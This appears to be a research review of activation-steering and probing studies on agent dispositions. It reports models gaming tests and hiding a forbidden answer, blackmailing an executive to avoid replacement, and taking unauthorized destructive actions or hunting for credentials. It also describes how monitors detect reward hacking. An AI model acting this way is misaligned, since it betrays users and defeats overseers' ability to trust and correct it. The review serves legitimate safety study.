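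The first and last rows are the same measurement with the sign reversed, so they can't count as separate evidence. The measurement is also misleading, because a run with no tool calls contains no questions and so scores as fully autonomous. When the autonomy vector made the agent stop using tools entirely, questions fell by d = 0.89, a larger drop than the 0.76 at a coefficient of 2, where the agent worked best.

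The two identical values of 1.29 are probably a ceiling. Suppose that 27 of the 50 unsteered runs contained no question, and that steering removed questions from all 50. The autonomy proxy then rises from 0.54 to 1, and the effect size is

$$d = \frac{1 - 0.54}{\sqrt{(0.253 + 0)/2}} \approx 1.29$$

where 0.253 is the variance of the unsteered scores and the steered scores have no variance. The same starting count also reproduces the row's other three values, with 46, 42 and 39 runs free of questions. If this reconstruction is right, the persistence and risk vectors have the highest possible autonomy score because they eliminated questions. By Yap's own account they put little in their place.

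Yap responds to the problem of mirrored proxies by pointing to tool use and risk, which don't come from the same count. The tool-use results support three of the vectors, but the effects of the persistence and risk vectors on tool use (0.25 and 0.26) aren't significant. The risk results are weaker support than they seem, because Yap divides by a total that includes questions, so removing questions raises the share of risky calls even if their number stays the same. That share was also zero without steering, so it could only go up.

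Part of the overlap may also come from how Yap defined the traits. Autonomy included avoiding requests for permission, and persistence included reluctance to escalate. In these scenarios both mean not asking the user, so vectors for the two traits should reduce questions even if the traits are separate. The deference prompts asked for literal compliance without challenges or suggestions, which an agent can show by doing the task without asking questions, but the deference score counts questions. Steering towards deference therefore lowered the score, though Yap still lists it as a borderline success because other tool calls increased.

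The experiment also has no random vectors for comparison. An agent whose main habit is asking questions might ask fewer of them after almost any strong disturbance. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the measured behaviour by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and by 7.81 at double that strength. Without such a comparison, the effect that all five vectors share could simply come from disturbing the model.

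The near-orthogonality is also hard to interpret because the vectors come from four different layers. Only the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors share a layer, and their cosine similarity in the residual stream is −0.065. Medium-sized effects are uncertain because the experiments used only fifty scenarios on one model.

Yap also acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison with plain mean-difference vectors. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) includes one for Gemma-2-9B-IT, though its autoencoder method steers inside the sparse features, which Yap avoided doing. On multiple-choice tests of six behaviours, the mean-difference vectors were better at raising all six and at lowering five. A simpler vector may therefore affect persistence or risk-taking more than Yap's results suggest.

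### A narrower explanation: the decision to call a tool

Some of what Yap attributes to agency could come from a more specific mechanism. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between calling a tool and replying in text. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write", which led Qwen3-8B to call a tool, and "discuss", which led it to reply in text. They averaged the difference in activations over 300 pairs, at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt. Adding this vector to the activations for "discuss" requests always produced a tool call, and subtracting it from those for "write" requests always prevented one.

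The vector still worked in web search, database queries and email, where a random vector of the same length changed no decisions. In long customer-service transcripts with 16 to 43 tools, adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. The random vector changed at most 1.5% of decisions. This is stronger evidence of control over behavior than Yap's, but the vector controls something closer to a switch than to a character trait. The template for formatting tool calls was enough on its own to make calls almost certain, and verbs such as "discuss" then suppressed them. How readily an agent acts may therefore depend heavily on a formatting instruction.

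This switch can't explain everything Yap found, because asking the user was itself a tool call in those scenarios. A vector that only made tool calls more likely should also have made the model ask more questions, but the autonomy vector did this only at its weakest setting.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, extracted separate vectors for code, search and asking the user in five models. The cosines between the vectors were all positive, from 0.32 to 0.64. This counts against asking and acting being simply opposite ends of one axis, since the asking vector should then point away from the other two. It doesn't show that the three vectors reflect a shared inclination to use tools, because each is measured from the same average activation for a reasoning step, which alone would produce cosines near 0.5 between otherwise unrelated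 vectors.

### Directions that predict without controlling

Yap's most useful comparison is between risk calibration and tool-use eagerness. The probes for both traits used the same autoencoder at the same layer and were almost equally accurate (R² = 0.795 and 0.792). But the tool-use vector increased tool calls other than questions by d = 0.39, while the best result for the risk vector was 0.00. Yap concludes that the risk direction correlates with cautious or bold behaviour but does not help cause it.

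Probe accuracy didn't guarantee control here. A probe can succeed by detecting any consistent difference between two kinds of prompt, including their wording, and the model doesn't have to use that difference when it chooses an action. Yap's term for the risk direction, "causally inert", is too strong, because steering along it removed the model's questions and slightly increased the risk-taking proxy (by 0.40 in the cross-trait table). The scenarios may also have offered few real risks, and a mean-difference vector might have worked better.

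Chen and colleagues found that the most accurate direction for reading a decision in Llama-3.1-70B was much worse at changing it than the mean-difference vector. A probe perfectly separated activations before a coding step from those before a reasoning step, but steering along its direction to reduce tool calls still left 1.235 per maths problem, compared with 0.235 for the mean-difference vector. Yap's vectors also come from probes, so a failure to steer with them may be due to the extraction method rather than the lack of a direction for the trait.

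Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a similar gap for risk-taking in Gemma 3 4B. People tend to take more risk after an open loss, such as a fall in the value of shares they still hold, than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett extracted a direction that separates open from settled outcomes, and it also separated them on new prompts. At first the direction seemed to predict bets, with each standard deviation along it associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After they controlled for prompt features such as subject and amount at stake, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

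Steering did not reliably shift the wager. The median change was zero at every strength, and steering in either direction raised the average slightly. However, the vector also barely changed whether the model called an outcome open or settled, so it may have had too little effect on the concept itself. The result is a reason for caution about treating projections as measurements of a tendency, but it is poor evidence that Gemma has no controllable attitude to risk.

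A probe's confidence on a case can also fail to predict how steering affects that case. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between the two.

### Steering only during generation

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its reply token by token. Yap applied the autonomy vector in one phase or in both, with a coefficient of 2:

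| When Yap added the vector | Effect on questions (d) | Effect on other tool calls (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Both phases | −0.76 | 1.01 |
| Prompt only | −0.64 | 0.61 |
| Generation only | −0.20 | 0.02 |

Neither effect in the last row was significant. Yap infers that the model decides during prompt processing whether to ask or act, then carries that decision forward in its recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text. If so, a monitor for autonomous tendencies would work better if it read the activations before the agent starts writing.

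Fifty scenarios are too few to establish the "zero effect" Yap describes. The uncertainty around each effect size is roughly ±0.4, so the data rule out an effect on tool calls as large as 1.01, but not one of 0.39, a size Yap counts as a success for tool-use eagerness.

Recurrent layers may not be needed to explain the null result either. Gong and colleagues found that the decision to call a tool was already present at the last position of the prompt in Qwen3-8B, which has no such layers. Steering that starts with the first generated token would come too late to affect that decision. It should still be able to influence which tool the agent names a few tokens later, so the timing explains only part of the null result.

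In other models, steering can clearly still change the choice during generation. Chen and colleagues had models begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "AskUser", and intervened only at the marker just before the heading. Adding their vector cut tool use on maths problems from 1.93 to 0.35 calls in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.55 to 0.13 in Mistral-Small. Timing may matter more than phase, because a vector has to act before the model makes the choice, and a multi-step task contains many choices. A disposition to persist would appear mainly in the later choices, after something has gone wrong.

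### How far a trait can be pushed

The inverted U also appears outside agent tasks. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20 for each of their 50 behaviours. Trait scores usually peaked at low or moderate coefficients and then declined, although a few formatting habits scored better with stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell steadily. The projection onto the trait direction keeps rising with the coefficient, so beyond the peak a higher projection corresponds to less of the trait. The projection is therefore a usable measure of the trait only within the normal range of the model's activations.

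Bas and Novak report a near-zero correlation between the separation of their examples and the success of steering, but this result is hard to interpret. They define separation in two ways, as a difference in activations and as a difference in judged trait scores, so it is unclear which measure failed to predict success. With 50 behaviours, the data are also compatible with a correlation of about 0.2 or −0.3. Still, it is safe to conclude that measuring separation cannot replace a steering test.

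They also argue that steering suits dispositions better than roles that require knowledge. Steering averaged 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits and 51.4 on public figures, while prompting the same model averaged 87.9 and 89.1. But they report that in the dose-response experiment, formatting habits and character types such as pirates reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the distinction between disposition and knowledge remains tentative.

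In Sun and Zhang's experiments with economic games, steering for altruism changed the model's reasoning as well as how much it gave. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per answer at a coefficient of −3 and almost never at +3, where the model wrote about kindness instead. Sun and Zhang concentrate on coefficients between −3 and 3 because at more extreme settings the model's stated reasons sometimes contradicted its choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

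They also separated the model's own altruism from its expectations of others. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict what another player would give. A vector for expected altruism shifted these predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did. A player may send money in a trust game out of generosity or because it expects a good return. Similarly, an agent may keep working because it is persistent or because it expects the next attempt to succeed, and counting its turns would not distinguish the two.

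### Risk, patience, power and survival

Steering attitudes to risk has been more successful when researchers build the vector from the model's choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, 2025) had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles, then compare the one it chose with a new random one. They repeated this for 3,000 choices and used the chosen gambles to estimate the model's preferences. They then fitted a regression that predicted these preferences from the activations, and used its coefficients as the steering vector.

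Zhu and colleagues tested their vector on four gambles from research on human decisions, such as a sure $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000. Depending on the direction of steering, the vector shifted choices towards the gamble or the safe option. A vector made by contrasting words for risk and safety had little effect. This may help to explain Yap's null result, since a direction for the idea of risk need not be the one that governs choices. However, they selected the best layer using the same four gambles, which probably inflates the effect. Steering worked best at layer 8 for changing the model's risk ratings of real-life events, but at layer 39 for changing its choices.

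Mráz and Shenk (2026) tested patience in Qwen3-32B in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for short-term answers from the average for long-term answers, then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another later. Without steering, the model recommended waiting once the later sum reached about 2.67 times the earlier one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Strong steering towards the short term raised this figure to 8.34, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. A random vector had smaller and less consistent effects.

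Mráz and Shenk went beyond stated preferences by having the model plan 180 trips. The plans passed more commonsense checks under moderate steering towards the long term, but fewer under steering towards the short term or very strong steering towards the long term. The improvement isn't clear evidence of patience, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and systematic than short-term ones, and a more systematic model might plan better without valuing the future more.

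The evidence on power-seeking and survival consists of models' answers to questions. Pham and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma-2-9B-IT gave to the multiple-choice answer showing a survival instinct. It was 0.67 without steering, and mean-difference vectors could lower it to 0.35 or raise it to 0.79. For myopia, roughly the opposite of patience, the probability was 0.24 without steering, and steering could lower it to 0.17 or raise it to 0.82. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* quotes a typical myopia item, which offers $10 now or $100 in a week. Steering can change which letter a model picks in such a question without affecting how it plans or works, and vectors often fail in new contexts.

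Scoring free-form answers is only slightly closer to measuring how a model behaves. The judge in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) scores how much willingness to gain or keep power an answer expresses. For survival instinct, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) uses GPT-4 to score how much comfort an answer expresses with humans deactivating or altering the model. A model could express complete acceptance of a shutdown but still interfere with one during a task, or express objections and not interfere.

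*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) doesn't involve steering, but it describes tests that would separate these cases. It measures power-seeking both with multiple-choice questions that set no task and in scenarios where the model acts as an agent and power could help it complete a task. To test self-preservation, it takes dilemmas that the model answers the same way every time, places them in an agent setting, and adds a threat to the model's survival if it chooses its usual option. If steering with a survival-instinct vector made the model abandon that option more often, and a random vector of the same length did not, the survival-instinct vector would have changed a decision that the model otherwise makes consistently.

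## Directions linked to cheating and rule-breaking

Most of the evidence on rule-bending comes from coding tasks in which a model can pass the tests without solving the problem, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Some researchers look for directions that represent the circumstances in which models cheat, such as desperation or a task going badly. Others build directions and probes from examples of cheating.

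### Directions for 171 emotions

A team at Anthropic began with emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion $e$ is

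$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar{h}_j$$

where $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation over the stories about $e$. The comparison is with the average of all the emotions, so the "desperate" direction captures what sets desperate stories apart from other emotional stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the components that explained half of the variation in emotionally neutral text, though their main findings held without this step.

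The directions respond to meaning and not only to emotional words. A message from a user who had lost a job and received an eviction notice projected strongly onto the "desperate" direction, though it didn't name the emotion. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the projection onto the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became dangerous, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

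The directions also predicted and changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. An activity's projection on "blissful" correlated with its score at 0.71, and its projection on "hostile" at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by an average of 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the directions that predicted preferences best also changed them most (r = 0.85). This agreement is unusually good, since prediction and control often did not match in the experiments on risk-taking and tool use. However,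 it concerns choices between short descriptions, not conduct during a task.

### "Desperate" and "calm" in two tests

The coding test used tasks whose requirements no legitimate solution could meet. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives an example in which the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The projection onto the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then wrote a shortcut that worked only because the test lists shared a mathematical property. The projection fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

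In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads company emails showing that another system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering. The released version rarely does so. The "desperate" direction was active while the model read the executive's pleading emails, then spiked as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail.

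In both tests, steering towards "desperate" increased the misconduct and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Damage to the model's reasoning probably doesn't explain this, since it would likely have moved the rates the same way under both kinds of steering. Anthropic plots the steered rates in charts but doesn't state them in the text. Approximate figures from second-hand accounts put blackmail at 72% under strong steering towards "desperate" and show reward hacking rising from about 5% to 70%.

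Other emotions had less regular effects. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail.

The two ways of increasing reward hacking produced different text. When Anthropic steered the model away from "calm", its output included text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning remained methodical and showed no emotion. A judge model that scored desperation from the text would miss those cases.

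Two independent studies of small open models found similar effects. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, Gemma 3 12B blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs on one fixed prompt. Steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction raised or lowered that rate, while steering along a direction for the decision itself had little effect. In *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, steering with emotion directions moved Gemma-2-2B's cheating rate between 4% and 44%, but suppressing a probe that predicted cheating did not reduce it. A direction for whether an agent has authorization also changed the rate, so the effect is not specific to emotions. Each study covers a single model, and the second reports a noise margin of about 15 percentage points in the judge's scores.

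### A direction for a task that is going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circumstances matter apart from the emotion. They had Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B write stories about 50 everyday tasks going well or badly, without using emotional words or stating how the task was going. None of the stories involved cheating. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call task badness.

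As a check, the researchers showed the models output from failed tests, along with a sentence giving the number of failures and the length of the test run in seconds. The projection rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds.

They then recorded the projection while the models worked on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests, where the honest outcome is to report that the task is impossible. In Qwen, the projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the typical size of an activation over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. In runs with tampering, the projection later fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks. It stayed at 5.6% in runs where the model failed honestly.

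However, no particular level marked the point at which Qwen cheated. Of the runs that never cheated, 73% at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so a monitor with one fixed threshold would raise many false alarms. The rise within a run was a better indicator. In about 77% of comparisons between a cheating run and an honest one, the cheating run showed the larger rise.

The other models showed only part of this pattern. In Gemma, task badness rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench, but not on a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work. In most of the business runs with cheating, the model opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, and the instructions left it unclear whether this was allowed. In GPT-OSS, on programming problems with a forbidden function that returned the answer, task badness was high throughout both the cheating runs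 and the honest failures, so it indicated failure rather than that the model was about to cheat.

Steering gave the clearest results. On one ImpossibleBench task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Subtracting the task badness direction with a coefficient of −0.125 lowered the rate to 83%. Doubling the strength to −0.25 brought it down to 39%, a coefficient of −0.375 left only 10%, and at −0.5 the cheating stopped entirely. On another task, where Qwen cheated in 41% of runs without steering, adding the direction at +0.25 raised the rate to 87%.

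At −0.25, Qwen still identified the tests as contradictory, but in the runs where it did not cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. At +0.25, it identified the contradiction just as often but stopped submitting honest fixes sooner. In this task, then, greater persistence went with less rule-bending. An agent that is persistent in the sense that it keeps trying may be less likely to cheat than one that quickly concludes that an honest solution is impossible.

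Cheating fell to zero at −0.5 for a different reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even directly after a message that they had failed. The zero rate therefore reflects an inability to register failure rather than honesty. The results at moderate steering strengths also call for some caution, because they come from one model and two tasks, and the natural rise before a cheat is only about a tenth of the change that steering at +0.25 produces.

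### A passing state or a readiness to cheat

These results may mean that the situation produces a temporary state, which then produces the cheating. In support of this reading, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, not the lasting state of any one character, including the Assistant. While the model writes a story, they track the characters' emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking the Assistant's. The projection at the last token before a reply predicted the reply's emotion much better (r = 0.87) than the projection at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). *Functional Emotion Without Character (2026)*, a philosophical paper about Aristotelian disposition, similarly treats the study as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

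On this reading, a high projection on "desperate" describes the model's circumstances rather than its character, just as anxiety during one difficult exam doesn't make someone an anxious person. Even without a lasting signal, the model still has access to information about its previous failures, because a transformer can attend to its activations for earlier tokens for as long as the transcript remains available.

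The other reading concerns what the model does once it is in that state. Let $d$ be the projection on "desperate" and write the probability of cheating as

$$P(\text{cheat}) = f(d)$$

The first reading is about $d$, which changes from token to token. A readiness to cheat when desperate would be a property of $f$, which could stay the same while $d$ changes.

Suppose ten failed tests raise $d$ from 1 to 5 in two models. Model A's cheating rate rises from 2% to 60%, and model B's from 2% to 5%. Both models become equally desperate, but A becomes far more likely to cheat. If A's cheating rate rose with $d$ in the same way in coding, accounting and negotiation, then "if desperate, then cheats" would describe a stable disposition, even though A rarely cheats when its work is going well. The sixth test for a disposition allows for this, because it lets a level vary by a rule that researchers state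 in advance.

Steering can measure $f$ because it sets $d$ to values that the situation alone wouldn't produce. Anthropic's results show that $f$ rises with $d$ for both impossible coding tasks and blackmail, which are such different kinds of misconduct that the results suggest a fairly general readiness to misbehave. But a rise in two settings doesn't establish that $f$ is stable. *Breaking Bad* shows the same difficulty with a different direction from "desperate", task badness. Most honest runs reached levels at which other runs cheated, and the relationship between task badness and cheating differed between models. A usable rule would also need variables such as whether a shortcut is available and whether the instructions forbid it.

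The difference between the two versions of Sonnet 4.5 also has more than one possible explanation. Further training may have made the released model less desperate in the blackmail scenario, or it may have weakened the effect of desperation on its choices. Only the second would be a change in the conditional disposition. Comparing the two versions' blackmail rates at the same projection onto the desperation direction would help distinguish these explanations, if the direction represents the same thing in both.

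### Misaligned actions in Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic used emotion directions, persona vectors and sparse autoencoder features to study a wider range of misconduct. The findings come from early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version engages in such misconduct much less often.

In one session, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in places where it should not have looked. Features related to security risks were active during the search, so the model represented the actions as risky. A feature that Anthropic labels "persist-after-failure" was active after each error, along with features for fallback methods and changes of approach. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model internally represents persistence during a real task, but the feature may respond to repeated attempts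 without causing them.

Anthropic tested causes for a related behaviour, hard-to-reverse actions that users had not authorized, such as deleting files. Researchers cut real transcripts just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there, with and without steering.

| Steering towards | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | less | more |
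| Negative emotions ("frustration", "paranoia") | more | fewer |
| Careful personas ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | more | fewer |

Unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern. Projections on positive emotions were higher before destructive actions than before a pause to think in otherwise similar transcripts, while projections on negative emotions and careful personas were lower. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative emotions and careful personas push it to stop and consider the risk. Given the same text, the final model had higher projections on careful personas than the pretrained model did. The researchers regard this as consistent with training having instilled a disposition to deliberate before acting.

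Steering towards a feature for a forbidden action didn't always encourage the action. In the credentials case, steering away from "unsafe and risky code" led the model to continue by ordinary means without considering the search. Steering towards it also made the search less frequent, because the model more often identified the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased misconduct, while stronger steering led mainly to refusals. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the action and a negative judgement of it. High activation of a "rule-breaking" feature could therefore precede either a violation or a refusal, so it is a poor measure of rule-bending by itself.

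Repeated failure had similar effects in Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.5. When Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved, activation of the "desperate" direction rose through the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled for a trivial case. In another session, the model tried 847 times to work around a broken tool that returned no output. Activation of the "frustrated" direction peaked early, while "desperate" rose gradually. The transcript doesn't show whether desperation kept the model going or merely accompanied the failures. In some other cases, Anthropic found raised activation of negative emotion directions before reward hacking.

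A few sessions also involved concealment. In one, the model came across an answer it had been told not to look up. It used the answer without saying so and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Features related to cheating and avoiding suspicion became active afterwards. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal representations indicate it is aware of the transgression.

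### Emotions or situations

The system card's results on emotion appear to conflict. Desperation, a negative emotion, rises before reward hacking, yet steering towards negative emotions makes destructive actions less likely. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that the emotion directions may only partly capture how the model represents its situation, including how many options remain, whether anyone is monitoring it and whether an action is reversible. In this account, the emotion directions overlap with these representations because people describe such situations in emotional language.

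This would explain why "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, have the same effect, since both fit a situation that calls for care. It would also explain why "desperate" falls when the model finds any way forward, including a cheat. In the proof session, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this would be odd if the directions represented emotions, because the model had achieved nothing.

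That last argument is weak, since a person who wrongly believes a proof is correct will also feel satisfied. The conflict is also smaller than it looks. Desperation and paranoia are both unpleasant, but desperation makes drastic measures more attractive while paranoia makes risks more salient, so there is no reason to expect them to affect behaviour in the same way. Peiris replies that assigning a different emotion to each case would make the emotional account hard to falsify, but the situational account has the same problem unless someone specifies the situations in advance.

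Peiris also claims at one point that steering for desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. This contradicts Anthropic's results, and Peiris's own description of them, in which such steering increased reward hacking.

The results from *Breaking Bad* give each side some support. Subtracting the task-badness direction, which was derived from stories without emotional words, reduced cheating in Qwen more than subtracting the desperation direction did. This favours the situational account. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the task-badness direction into parts, subtracting the part related to mood reduced cheating the most.

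Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions during the sessions that involved concealment. For those sessions, the system card reports only results from features and from a tool that describes activations in words. If the emotion directions did not change while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss that kind of misconduct. A second test would check whether features for reward hacking become active before activation along the "desperate" direction rises. If they did, desperation would be less likely to be the cause of the reward hacking.

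Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating in Sonnet 4.5, while steering towards "relaxed" increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview. This is evidence against a single direction for rule-bending, though the comparison isn't strict because the models differ. The tendencies to cheat when stuck and to act without permission may well be separate traits with different causes.

### Probes for cheating, and how far they transfer

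Building directions from examples of cheating avoids the question of what desperation represents. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied 103 long coding transcripts from Qwen3.5-27B, 42 of which contained a successful hack. They made one direction from passages in which the model planned or carried out a hack and another from passages in which it declined to. The two directions overlapped (cosine 0.35), probably because both kinds of passage occur when the model is about to finish. Subtracting one from the other removed the shared part.

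The projection on the resulting direction was volatile before a hack, which led Meek and colleagues to investigate brief spikes as a warning sign in addition to the average level. They also used the direction to limit cheating with a cap, which changes an activation only when its projection $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\, p - \tau)\,v$$

With a threshold of 5, a projection of 8 drops to 5 and a projection of 4 stays the same. Directions from coding tasks reportedly also reduced reward hacking in non-coding tasks. This is the best evidence so far that one direction can control cheating in different domains, but it doesn't show that the direction can accurately detect cheating in a new domain.

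Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. Simple probes in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL (2026)* were highly sensitive to response length, so the researchers switched to a design that gives more weight to the most relevant tokens. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (2026)* has successive versions of a model assess the same fixed solutions, so that a change in the probe's score reflects a change in the model rather than in the text.

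In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of transfer to new problems and prompts. They collected 173,561 coding runs from Qwen3-8B and trained probes on its activations as it wrote code. On problems absent from the training data, their best single probe, which was trained to recognize attempts to cheat, ranked a run with a shortcut above an honest run on the same problem 98.7% of the time. When the tests were editable, the same kind of probe ranked attempts correctly 98.1% of the time after training on attempts, but only 65% of the time when the training labels counted only successful cheats. Attempts are the better target for measuring a disposition because a failed cheat reflects the same willingness as a successful one.

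A simple classifier that read only the finished files reached 98.5%. Much of what the probe detects is therefore visible in the code. The probe has an advantage earlier in the last turn, when it ranked 79.4% of pairs correctly a tenth of the way through and 91.7% halfway through. Some of this early information may come from previous turns, in which the model may already have tried a shortcut.

The prompts for the training runs told the model to pass the tests by any means. In the version where the model couldn't edit the tests, they also allowed a program that only recognized the example inputs. Taking a shortcut under those instructions hardly breaks a rule, so the probe may have learned to detect a style of code rather than a willingness to cheat. Jiang and colleagues therefore removed the permission from the prompts and applied the same probe without retraining it.

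| Task | Shortcuts with permission | Shortcuts without it | Unpermitted shortcuts the probe caught | Honest runs it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests locked | 21.6% | 0.9% | 73% | 0.1% |
| Tests editable | 16.3% | 19.5% | 82% | 3.0% |

The first row is based on only 37 unpermitted shortcuts, and both rows come from the same collection of programming problems. In this limited data, the probe kept working when the instructions changed. With the new instructions, the rate of shortcuts fell to about one twenty-fourth of its earlier level when the tests were locked and rose slightly when they were editable.

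## How trait levels move with conversation and question wording

Researchers can track where a model's activations fall along a fixed direction as circumstances change. Lu and colleagues did this with a direction for the Assistant, the model's default character, and found that the model's position depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. Ma and colleagues measured personality traits in a similar way and got nearly the same score every time. The results are compatible because Ma and colleagues varied only the wording of their prompts, while Lu and colleagues varied the whole conversation.

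### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues built the axis from the 275 roles that Gemma, Qwen and Llama played. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge model rated whether each answer took on the role fully, partly or not at all. The role's vector was the average activation over the answers that took on the role. The models also answered the same questions without a role, with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

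The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average default activation and $r_1, \dots, r_R$ are the vectors for the fully played roles. A high projection means that the model is close to its default character.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar axis (cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer). Its first component had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits at the other. The default Assistant lay only 3% of the way in from the extreme role on this component, but well inside the range on the next nine. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main component ran roughly from conscientious to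 impulsive. These models' characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how close they are to the Assistant. However, all the role components together explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations over ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects content and syntax.

Steering confirmed that the axis affects which character the model plays. When a prompt told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it. After being steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

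### Drift in simulated conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the Assistant persona without such steering by simulating conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. A second model (Kimi K2, Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) played the user, and the model under study had no system prompt. For each subject, the simulated user had one of five backstories and one of 20 topics per backstory, so each pair of models produced 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long.

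In coding conversations, all three models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well away from it, whichever model played the user. They mostly stayed near the Assistant in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Lu and colleagues chart the drift but don't give figures for its size in the text. Each point is an average over conversations, so individual coding conversations could have varied more than the flat line suggests.

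Lu and colleagues then used regression to predict the model's position from the user's latest message alone. They converted 15,000 messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The model tended to be near the Assistant after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and far from it after emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

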